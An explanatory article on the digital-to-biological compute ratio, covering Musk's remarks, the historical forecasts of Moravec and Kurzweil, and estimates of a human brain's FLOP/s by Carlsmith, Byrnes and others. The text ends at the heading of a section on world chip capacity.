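# The ratio of digital to biological computing: how it is estimated and what it says about AI

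## What the ratio measures and where the idea comes from

The digital-to-biological compute ratio is the computing capacity ("compute") of the world's AI chips divided by the estimated capacity of all living human brains. Such comparisons go back decades, but the phrase comes from Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX. On 2 August 2022 he wrote on Twitter: "The ratio of digital to biological compute is growing fast. Worth tracking."

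The post gave no number or method. DailyO (2022), an Indian news and opinion site, reproduced it and had to interpret it. The article quoted a reader who took biological compute to mean humanity's collective brainpower, which is surely right, but it also suggested a second meaning, technology built from DNA or living cells. Musk seems to have made a stronger claim later that year. *Today's Artificial Intelligence is Like an Abacus* (2022), a blog post of 29 December, quotes him calling the ratio of total digital to total biological compute "the key metric to watch", though a blog is weak evidence for the exact wording.

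Most of Musk's other versions are about intelligence. Years before the 2022 post, he told "Axios on HBO" that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence "by a substantial margin" (Axios, *Elon Musk*). On 6 May 2024, at the Milken Institute's conference in Los Angeles, he predicted, without giving a date, that more than 99 per cent of all intelligence would eventually be digital, according to Axios' *Musk* (2024). In the fuller account that Nordot carried, he made the same claim by saying that biological intelligence would end up at "less than 1 per cent" of the total.

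Musk put dates on his prediction in 2026. In February the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an interview, *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space*, in which Musk guessed that AI would exceed the sum of all human intelligence in "five or six years", and that the human share would fall below 1 per cent at some later point. He said much the same in July to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports the prediction as "within five years", but the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) is looser, with "around five years" and then "roughly five years is my guess". The interview came out on 23 July, three days after it was recorded, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Both forecasts point to about 2031.

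### The formula

Written out, the ratio is:

R = (number of chips × operations per chip per second) / (number of people × operations per brain per second)

If a town has 100 people and 50 AI chips, and each chip can do 2 × 10^15 operations per second and each brain 10^15, then the chips' total and the brains' total are both 10^17 operations per second, and R is 1. If each brain can instead do 10^16, R falls to 0.1 with the same number of chips. Any error in the brain figure therefore changes R by the same factor, and published estimates of that figure differ by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

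R can also be read as the number of brain-equivalents of chips per living person, where a brain-equivalent is the chip capacity that matches one human brain. In the first version of the town, each chip is worth two brain-equivalents and there is one chip for every two people, so R is 1.

Musk's percentages are shares of total capacity rather than values of R. The digital share is digital capacity divided by digital plus biological capacity, or R/(1 + R). The two measures are easy to confuse, and the error is large when the digital share is high. A biological share of 1 per cent, for example, means 99 units of digital capacity for every biological unit, so R = 99. "AI exceeds the sum of all human intelligence", if read as a statement about computing, requires only that R be greater than 1.

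| R | Digital share | Biological share | Musk's matching phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 1% | about 99% | |
| 0.1 | about 9% | about 91% | |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | AI equals "the sum of human intelligence" |
| 10 | about 91% | about 9% | |
| 99 | 99% | 1% | biological intelligence at 1 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 0.0001% | "a million times more silicon intelligence" |

Going from R = 1 to R = 99 takes between six and seven doublings, so Musk's two milestones are years apart even if chip capacity doubles every year. The ratio is better than the share for tracking a trend, because the share barely changes at either end of the scale even when R doubles. If R goes from 0.001 to 0.002, for example, the biological share falls only from 99.9 to 99.8 per cent. Musk told the Milken audience that the biological percentage "grows smaller with each passing month", which is true whenever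 R is rising but doesn't show how far along the process is.

### Compute is not intelligence

Musk uses "compute" and "intelligence" interchangeably. Compute can be added up, because two identical chips can do twice as many operations per second as one. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and it is hard to say what the sum of eight billion people's intelligence would be. A thousand people who cannot prove a theorem do not add up to one person who can. Better software can also solve problems that the old software could not solve on the same chips, without changing R.

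Musk gave an example at the same 2024 event, when he said that SpaceX used "basically no AI". He had asked AI systems about rocket engine design, electrochemistry and the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations), and the answers, Axios reported, had been "terrible". The chips that produced those answers still counted in full towards the world's computing capacity. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, but no one could have predicted from a count of operations when the answers would become good.

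In the interview with Patel, Musk uses a third quantity when he asks how many "petawatts of intelligence" will be silicon and how many biological. Watts measure power, and chips and brains may perform different numbers of operations per watt, so a ratio in watts can differ greatly from a ratio in operations. A few minutes later he supposes a million times more silicon intelligence than biological and concludes that it would be foolish to expect humans to keep control of it. In July he moved from the sum of human intelligence to the claim that there "really won't be anything that AI can't do better than humans", apart perhaps from being human. Both claims may be right, but R doesn't measure control or ability, so inferring either claim from it requires a further argument.

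### FLOP/s and the H100-equivalent

The usual unit for the top of the fraction is FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. Almost all of the computation in AI programs consists of these operations.

How many of them a chip can do depends on how precisely it stores the numbers. A 16-bit format can distinguish 65,536 values and an 8-bit format only 256. The research institute Epoch AI explains in Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* that formats with more bits are more precise but need more storage and more computing, and that AI developers have been moving to lower precision. A chip's peak speed usually varies inversely with the number of bits, so the same piece of silicon looks about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. A figure in FLOP/s without a format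 attached is therefore ambiguous by a factor of two or more. (Some 8-bit formats hold only whole numbers, which strictly makes the operations on them something other than floating-point. People mostly say FLOP/s anyway.)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips from different companies into H100-equivalents, or H100e, so that they can be compared. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and its specified peak speed is about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a specified peak speed about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The world's total had passed 15 million H100e when Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

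These figures all describe capacity on paper. Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy and warns that real performance can differ from the specification. A chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data from memory or sits in storage. The sales figures are meant to cover chips that manufacturers have delivered, whether or not a data centre has switched them on. Musk told Patel that by the end of 2026 chips would probably be "piling up" because their owners could not find the electricity to run them. Such chips would add to the world's computing capacity without increasing how much of it is used.

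### Moravec and Kurzweil

Long before Musk's post, people compared computers with brains to forecast when machines would match humans. At first they focused on the price of enough hardware to match one brain's computing power.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) estimates that the retina detects edges and movements at a million points about ten times a second, and that a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, which comes to a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so a whole brain would need about 10^14 instructions per second. An earlier estimate, which Moravec describes in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, used the same figure for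 the retina but got a tenth as much for the brain, 10^13, because it scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size.

Moravec then extended the historical fall in the cost of computing. From his earlier estimate, he expected a $10,000 computer to match the brain's operations by about 2020 or 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. The best supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his target, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. He specified cheap machines because he thought no one would spend that much on one artificial person when there were "millions of inexpensive original-model humans" around.

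The step from one brain to all of them came from Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, he forecast that by 2019 a $4,000 device would match a brain, at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He also forecast that more than 10 per cent of the combined computing capacity of human brains and human technology would be nonhuman. That percentage is the digital share, forecast 23 years before Musk's post, and it corresponds to R above one ninth. The physicist Seth Lloyd made a looser comparison in a talk preserved in Edge's *How Fast, How Small, and How Powerful?*, saying that computers could already process a "significant fraction" of the information that humans as a species can.

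In 2005 Kurzweil estimated the computing capacity of all human brains combined. The appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), assumes 10^16 calculations per second per brain and ten billion brains, for a total of 10^26. It projects that $1,000 would buy the capacity of one brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049. The book's main text compares brains with the computing capacity of the new machines produced each year. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasting, reconstructs the argument. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so each year would add 10^26 calculations per second, equal to the capacity of the human race. By the mid-2040s the yearly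 addition would be a billion times larger, and Kurzweil places the "singularity", a profound and disruptive change in human capability, at that point.

AI Impacts found two problems with Kurzweil's estimate that also apply to Musk's version. Kurzweil wanted to compare total machine computing with total human computing, but he calculated a year's production of computing capacity, which is neither the installed stock nor the computing actually done that year. (AI Impacts thought the numbers would probably be close in practice if hardware lasts only a few years.) The more serious problem is that nothing in the arithmetic explains why the world should change at a billionfold lead and not at equality a decade earlier. Kurzweil called hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain.

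Kurzweil's record at forecasting this far ahead is poor. *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) used volunteers to judge the 1999 book's predictions for 2019 and found more than half of them strongly wrong. The book's predictions for 2009 had split about evenly between right and wrong. But the 2019 list includes reliable household robots everywhere and automated driving on nearly all roads, so the tally is weak evidence about the hardware forecasts in particular.

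### What an estimate has to settle

The ratio depends on which chips are counted. Epoch AI tracks dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which make up the large majority of AI computing capacity. Musk's second post refers to "total digital" compute, which would also include every laptop, phone and games console. Counting only AI chips makes more sense if the question is about AI, since a phone playing a film is not doing work that a brain would otherwise have to do.

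The choice of which brains to count matters less, because the errors it introduces are very small compared with the uncertainty about what a single brain does. Counting everyone alive, including babies, is simple, and leaving out children and retired people would shrink the denominator by roughly a third. Kurzweil used a round figure of ten billion, which was well above the world's population in 2005 and is still above it now.

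That uncertainty begins with the word "operation", which has a definite meaning on a chip. A brain has no instruction set, so anyone making the estimate has to choose whether to count signals crossing the connections between neurons, the finer behaviour of each neuron and connection, or the instructions an efficient program would need to do the same job. Moravec chose the last of these and said his figure was probably too low to simulate actual neurons. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives 10^16 calculations per second for reproducing what the brain's regions do, and a thousand times more, 10^19, for simulating the important details of every neuron and connection.

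R can compare either capacity or use, but the choice should be the same on both sides of the fraction. Ownership is a poor guide to use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates the computing that leading AI developers use separately from what they own. A brain has no obvious equivalent of a chip's specification, and it can't sit unused as a chip can, because it keeps working during sleep. Kurzweil listed the ability to run at peak capacity among the advantages of machines, but real chips often fall short of their peak. An estimate that compares a chip's specification with a brain's everyday activity will therefore make R too high.

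## How much computing a human brain does

A brain has no specification to look up, so people estimate how much computer hardware it would take to do the same work. The most thorough attempt is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts, many of them neuroscientists.

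He asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can, given the right software. His examples include reviewing a paper submitted to *Nature* within a week, about as well as an average peer reviewer, and getting a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam mathematics competition in six hours. He considered only inputs and outputs, which let him set aside questions about consciousness. He also assumed that the computer always has enough memory, and can move data fast enough, to keep its arithmetic units busy, which is often not true of real chips.

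### Counting signals between neurons

Carlsmith puts most weight on a method that starts from anatomy, which he calls the mechanistic method. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, the cells that specialise in signalling (the count he cites is 86 billion, give or take 8 billion). A neuron fires by sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a fibre that branches out to thousands of other neurons. The junctions are synapses. A spike arriving at a synapse can release a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The estimate is then:

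operations per second = synapses × signals per synapse per second × operations per signal

Most sources give an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. The count is uncertain partly because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death.

The signalling rate is harder to estimate. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but recordings in living animals usually find rates between 0.01 and 10. Carlsmith trusts estimates based on the brain's energy use more than these recordings, since electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. He cites a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has enough energy for an average of about 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Lennie got 0.94 when he chose assumptions that all lowered the estimated energy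 per spike, and he found that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Carlsmith settles on an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

The low estimate is 10^13 signals per second, from 10^14 synapses each carrying 0.1 signals per second. The high estimate is 10^15, from 10^15 synapses each carrying one signal per second. Older estimates are often higher because they assumed much faster firing. Kurzweil's 1999 figure of 2 × 10^16, for example, assumed 10^14 connections each making 200 calculations per second. At one signal per second, the same connections give 10^14.

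The last input is the number of operations per signal. In the simplest model it is one, because the computer only has to add the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. Studies of how finely synapses grade their strength give estimates from a quarter of a bit to about five bits, so Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough. Epoch AI uses the same precision to compare chips. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated 40 operations per signal, to capture how each signal's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith's high figure is 100, which covers Sarpeshkar's estimate and leaves a margin for whatever else the simple model misses. The total for synapses is therefore 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

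A neuron also has to combine its inputs and either fire or not. Simulating this can require a meaningful amount of computing, even though there are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses. The synapse estimate counts work only when a signal arrives, while simulations usually recalculate each neuron at every small time step, perhaps 1,000 times a second. The amount of computing also depends on the model of the neuron. The simplest, from artificial neural networks, adds up the inputs and applies one simple operation to the sum. Eugene Izhikevich's spiking model uses two equations to reproduce many of the firing patterns of real neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley model calculates the flow of ions through the cell's membrane. The model here that needs the most computing is a deep neural network that David Beniaguev and colleagues trained in 2020 to imitate a single neuron of the cortex.

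| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial neuron, updated every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model | 13,000 | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 1.2 million | about 10^17 |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network | 2 × 10^10 | about 2 × 10^21 |

Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin–Huxley model is already more detailed than the brain's tasks require, and he uses it for the top of his range. His estimate for firing decisions is therefore 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the same as for synapses.

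The last row of the table is the best evidence that this is far too low. Beniaguev and colleagues found that an artificial network needed seven layers with 128 channels each to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors, a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. So the difficulty seems to come from the effect of these receptors, which simple models leave out.

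Carlsmith treats the result as suggestive but not as strong evidence. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network might be enough, and they were predicting voltages and individual spikes more precisely than the brain may need. Also, being hard to predict doesn't show that a neuron does a lot of useful computing. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer that may be needed to predict it. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed an experiment that would help settle this, in which a living cortical neuron would be taught to classify handwritten digits. If it learned, the case for much higher figures would be strong.

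On the other side, Dario Amodei, who was then advising Open Philanthropy and now runs Anthropic, argued that the shape of a neuron limits how much computation its branches can add. A neuron's inputs arrive on a tree of dendrites, and each branch may transform the sum of its own inputs before passing it on. If an addition counts as one operation and a transformation as ten, a neuron with 1,000 inputs needs 1,010 operations without branches and 1,120 with ten branches of 100 inputs each. A tree can't have more transformations than inputs, so even the most elaborate one needs only about 11 times as many operations as a neuron without branches.

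Carlsmith points out a flaw in that argument. It counts computation for every input at every time step, while his synapse estimate counts computation only when a signal arrives. If the branches need recalculating every millisecond, a few hundred of them per neuron could multiply his total by 100 or more.

The estimate must also include learning, and Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations per signal for this as well. Slow physical changes should take little computing to model. Adult mice, for example, replace only 3 to 5 per cent of their dendritic spines, the small bumps where many synapses sit, in two weeks. The standard training method for artificial networks roughly doubles the work of running them, and several of his experts favoured something in that range for the brain. One of them, Konrad Kording, also suggested that the brain might be tuning its ion channels, which would raise the figure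 considerably because they are far more numerous than synapses.

The brain has other ways of signalling, but Carlsmith doubts that they change the total much. Glia, the brain's other cells, are about as numerous as neurons, but by one estimate each uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron. Neuropeptides, which are larger signalling molecules, spread slowly to whole groups of cells, and a nerve terminal may have to fire about 400 times to release one packet of them. Electrical synapses, which connect two cells directly, are harder to dismiss. They are rarer than chemical synapses, but if a simulation had to update them every millisecond, they would need to be about 1,000 times rarer to add little to the total.

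The weak point of the method is that nobody knows which details matter. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, no one had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Computing power wasn't the main obstacle. In 2017 Kording and Eric Jonas applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor whose design is fully known and which they could observe and manipulate completely. The methods found structure in the data but didn't reveal how the chip processes information, so it is hard to be confident about what they miss in a brain.

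### Scaling up from the retina and the visual cortex

In the functional method, researchers find a program that does the same job as one part of the brain, count the program's operations, and multiply by how many times bigger the whole brain is than that part. This way they don't have to decide which details of the brain matter. Moravec's estimate from the retina uses this method.

Carlsmith keeps Moravec's estimate of a billion calculations per second for the retina but scales it up by a wider range. The brain is between 1,000 and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use, so the estimate for the whole brain is between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations per second. Moravec had assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, but it also does other things, such as adapting to different lighting, and its output can correspond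 to a position ahead of a moving object.

More recent programs imitate the retina better but need far more computing. Carlsmith estimates, with little confidence, that deep networks trained to predict the firing of the retina's million output cells would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s to cover all of them. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. The two estimates for the retina differ by a factor of at least 10,000 even before any scaling. The networks may be using far more arithmetic than the job requires. The retina may also be a poor sample of the brain, because it is more specialised than the rest and changes less with experience.

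The other candidate is the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith's summary of his findings, uses EfficientNet-B2 as an example. This program sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, using about 10^9 operations per picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so the program would need about 10^10 FLOP/s to match their speed. It is less accurate than a person, and Carlsmith's middle guess is that matching human performance would take 100 times as much computing, or 10^12 FLOP/s.

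The visual cortex has perhaps 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons. Carlsmith guesses that it uses 1 per cent of its capacity for anything like sorting pictures, which makes 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain. Dividing 10^12 FLOP/s by those shares gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His more generous and more conservative guesses give results from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

He describes the two guesses as "very made-up", and a tenfold error in either one changes the estimate tenfold. If sorting pictures uses a tenth as much of the visual cortex as he guessed, his estimate of the brain's FLOP/s should be ten times higher.

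K. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, used the same approach with more tasks. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he compared programs for recognising images, transcribing speech and translating text with the parts of the brain that do similar things. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists his 2018 conclusion that the brain's "basic functional capacity" is less than 10^15 FLOP/s. Using three tasks instead of one makes the result less likely to depend on a single odd comparison. But all three comparisons still require guessing how much of the brain is involved, and the narrow programs don't do most of what the same tissue does.

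### The energy limit

According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most 20 / (3 × 10^-21), or about 7 × 10^21, bits per second.

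Converting bits into FLOP/s requires estimating how many bits each operation erases. Ordinary arithmetic takes in two numbers and puts out one, so an 8-bit operation erases about eight bits. An ideal computer running on the same power as the brain could therefore perform about 10^21 operations per second. Actual multiplier circuits erase many more bits in intermediate steps, which lowers the limit to about 10^19.

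This limit applies only to a computer that works the way chips do. In theory, a machine can carry out long computations while erasing very little information. If the brain did that, chips might need more FLOP/s to match it than the limit allows.

Carlsmith thinks this is unlikely, and several of the experts he asked were confident that the brain is nowhere near the limit. Much of the brain's energy goes to moving signals around. A typical spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 times kT, and it would be surprising if each spike needed to erase billions of bits. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum. If the whole brain is that wasteful, it processes roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits per second, which is close to the range estimated by counting signals. This check is rough because bits aren't FLOPs and the 1998 figures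 come from particular cells.

### Counting communication

Computers and brains both spend much of their time and energy moving data, so AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* compares them by how fast they move signals. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, comes from a supercomputer benchmark that measures how many links a machine follows each second as it searches a huge random network.

A brain can't run the benchmark, so AI Impacts estimates its score by treating a signal crossing a synapse as roughly like following a link in a network. It multiplies 1.8 × 10^14 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses by 0.1 to 2 signals per second, which gives 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The best supercomputer in the November 2014 rankings scored 2.3 × 10^13 TEPS, which is within that range.

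To convert this estimate from TEPS to FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared the two measures in eight supercomputers and found roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the same ratio holds for brains, the estimate for a human brain is about 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

The AI Impacts estimate is not independent support for a high number, because it starts with the same multiplication of synapses by firing rates that Carlsmith uses. Its result is higher because it then counts more than 500 operations per signal, where he counts 1 to 100. The 500 comes from supercomputers, which are built to be good at arithmetic but leave most of that capacity idle while searching a network. The TEPS figure is more useful than its conversion to operations, but it treats all networks as alike, even though the benchmark's networks have about 32 links per node and a neuron has thousands.

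Paul Christiano, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, also started from communication but got a much lower figure. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* (2020), which records his conversations with Carlsmith, gives his loose estimate that the brain moves information no better than a V100, an older Nvidia chip that can do about 10^14 FLOP/s. If computing capacity scales with communication capacity, the brain does about 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The two communication estimates therefore differ by a factor of 100 to 3,000, depending on the machine used for comparison. Carlsmith didn't vet either of them.

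### Carlsmith's conclusion

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is "more likely than not" enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 is necessary at under 10 per cent. He also gives a median of about 10^15 for one kind of brain model. This report takes its central value of 10^15 from these estimates, which makes one H100 worth about two brains on paper.

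These are Carlsmith's personal degrees of belief, and he acknowledges that they may be biased. He didn't try to interview a representative sample of neuroscientists, and he suspects that the people he spoke to lean towards low figures. He gives the most weight to counting signals. He treats the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low, and gives even less weight to the retina networks that need a lot of computing.

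Overall, he finds the arguments for an estimate below the 10^13 to 10^17 range more persuasive than those for one above it. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling each one may be wasteful. The brain also had to evolve from earlier nervous systems, using only cells and limited energy. And counting physical events can overstate computing power. Counting the events in a chip's transistors, for example, would give a figure well above the chip's actual FLOP/s.

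But "more likely than not" is compatible with a 40 per cent chance that 10^15 is too low. If the right figure were 10^21, using 10^15 would make the digital-to-biological ratio a million times too high.

### Simulating a brain

Some published figures are far higher than any of Carlsmith's. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated what it would take to emulate a human brain, that is, to run a working copy of it in software. AI Impacts reports their figures for the three levels of detail that participants at a workshop they held thought most plausible:

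- 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons
- 10^22 for the electrical behaviour inside each cell
- 10^25 for the cell's chemistry as well

Their full list runs from 10^15, for a model that lumps neurons into populations, to 10^43 for following single molecules.

Most of the difference comes from the level of detail, but even the spiking network is ten times the top of Carlsmith's range. Part of the reason is how they count. A simulation that updates 10^15 synapses every millisecond makes 10^18 updates per second, even though most of the synapses are silent at any moment. Carlsmith counts only the signals, of which there are at most 10^15. (He also notes that the method Sandberg and Bostrom use in the rest of their table seems to give 10^19 for the spiking network, so the figures are rough even on their own terms.)

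A simulation doesn't have to update silent synapses. In 2009 an IBM group built a simulator that updated neurons at every step but synapses only when a signal arrived. The group still estimated that simulating a human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s, so skipping silent synapses doesn't by itself bring a simulation down to Carlsmith's figures.

Emulating a brain is more demanding than doing the same tasks with Carlsmith's hypothetical software, because an emulation must also reproduce how the brain does them, including any detail that might matter. Software that only has to do the same tasks may not need most of that detail.

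### Is 10^14 enough?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks Carlsmith is too cautious. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75 per cent chance that a single gaming PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann at human speed. The card can do 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. His estimate is for about three years after people learn how to build such an AI, when they have had time to make it efficient.

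Byrnes lowers Carlsmith's count of signals to between 10^13 and 10^14 per second. He thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better guess than 10^15, partly because neurons with many thousands of synapses are not typical of the whole brain. He also thinks one operation per signal is plenty. He would then cut the result by roughly another factor of 100, because a programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithms could write them directly for a chip without simulating neurons. This would make 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound.

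The estimate depends heavily on the factor of 100, which Byrnes says he is stating without justification, though he does offer analogies. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but it takes orders of magnitude longer to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. In December 2025 he added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful software copy of it struggled to make one run at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s people were already playing the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using less exact emulators that were good enough.

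The analogies show that the saving can be enormous, but not that it is for the brain, because in each case someone already understood what the machine was doing. Byrnes recognises this, and thinks that if he is badly wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with brute force.

Commenters on his post objected that he was counting the wrong operations. One agreed with about 10^14 signals per second but pointed out that they are sparse: each neuron connects to few of the others, and most connections are idle. AI chips reach their advertised speeds by multiplying large, dense blocks of numbers. Putting the brain's network into such blocks would mean filling in at least ten times as many connections, or 10^15, mostly with zeros, and computing all of them 100 times a second, which takes 10^17 FLOP/s. And if the chip has to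 fetch a byte from memory for each operation, 10^14 operations per second need 10^14 bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can fetch 10^12, so the job would take 100 of them.

Another commenter, a computer engineer who works on AI chips, thought memory was the real problem. Updating 6.8 × 10^13 synapses 1,000 times a second takes 6.8 × 10^16 operations a second, or 34 H100s at 2 × 10^15 each. (The commenter got 17 by using a higher figure for the chip's speed.) But storing one byte per synapse takes 68 terabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the brain would take about 850 chips, 25 times as many as the arithmetic requires.

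Byrnes answers both by saying that software doesn't have to copy the brain synapse by synapse. He originally guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which a 4090 could read through 100 times a second. In June 2024 he raised this to 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. He says the change makes little difference to his conclusion, but it seems to matter more than that, because a 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory. If the true figure is near the top of his new range, the contents of the brain no longer fit on the card.

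He also compares the brain with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. He assumes that a tenth of the brain deals with language and related concepts, and that a thought takes about 0.3 seconds. If the whole brain runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, that part does 3 × 10^12 operations per thought. He estimates that one pass forwards and backwards through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11 operations, a tenth as many, while the commenter who raised sparsity puts it at about 8 × 10^11. Assuming instead that a thought takes as many operations as one of these passes gives another functional estimate, of about 1 × 10^13 to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This is probably too low, because GPT-3 was a good deal worse at thinking than most people.

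Many people expect much higher figures. When Byrnes wrote, the median of 108 forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus was that a human-level AI would need 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes considers that figure at least 3,000 times too high.

This is largely a disagreement about the burden of proof. Some of the neuroscientists Carlsmith interviewed start from simple models that have had some success and want evidence that more detail is necessary. Others start from the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before leaving anything out. Stephen Larson, who works on simulating *C. elegans*, argued for planning for the most demanding case while the question is open. That is sensible for building a simulation, but a best guess is more useful for estimating a ratio, and the evidence for very high figures is thin. The objections about sparsity and memory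 are stronger. They suggest that even if 10^14 or 10^15 well-chosen operations are enough in principle, today's chips may need a rated capacity many times higher.

### What "the FLOP/s of a brain" means

Much of the spread in these estimates comes from people answering different questions. Some count the signals that cross synapses each second, of which there are probably between 10^13 and 10^15. Others estimate the hardware needed to simulate a brain, and their answers range from 10^15 to 10^43 depending on how faithful the simulation has to be. A third group estimates the hardware needed to match what a brain can do, which depends on the best software anyone could write. Only this last quantity bears directly on whether chips can replace brains, and it is the hardest to estimate by studying brains.

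Carlsmith explains why with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge over a river, and the only existing bridge is made of steel. By studying it, you can work out that 100,000 bricks would surely do the same job, but you still won't know the smallest number that would, since a cleverer design might need far fewer. And if someone asks how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to, you can't answer until they say what they want to know.

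He finds the same trouble with every attempt to define a brain's equivalent in FLOP/s. If the software can work in any way it likes, the relevant number is a theoretical minimum, which no one can learn by studying brains. If it has to work like a brain, someone has to decide how similar it must be. One could count only software that people could realistically find or train, but then the number depends on the state of AI research. Treating the brain as a computer with its own specification leads back to the same problems.

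A figure for "the FLOP/s of a brain" is a claim that a computer performing that many operations per second, with software of a certain kind, could do what the brain does. It is not a measured property like the brain's weight or power consumption. The computing speed needed to replace a Super Nintendo is similarly ambiguous, even though engineers know everything about the console. A 25-megahertz PC is enough for most players, but satisfying a purist takes a 3-gigahertz PC, and neither figure is the console's true speed.

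A claim that a certain amount of computing is enough to match a human brain can still be right or wrong. If software running on 10^14 FLOP/s does everything a human brain can do, then 10^14 FLOP/s is enough, whatever goes on inside neurons. Better software can only lower the amount known to be enough. A failed attempt at 10^14 FLOP/s would prove much less, because the software might be at fault.

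## How much computing the world's chips can do

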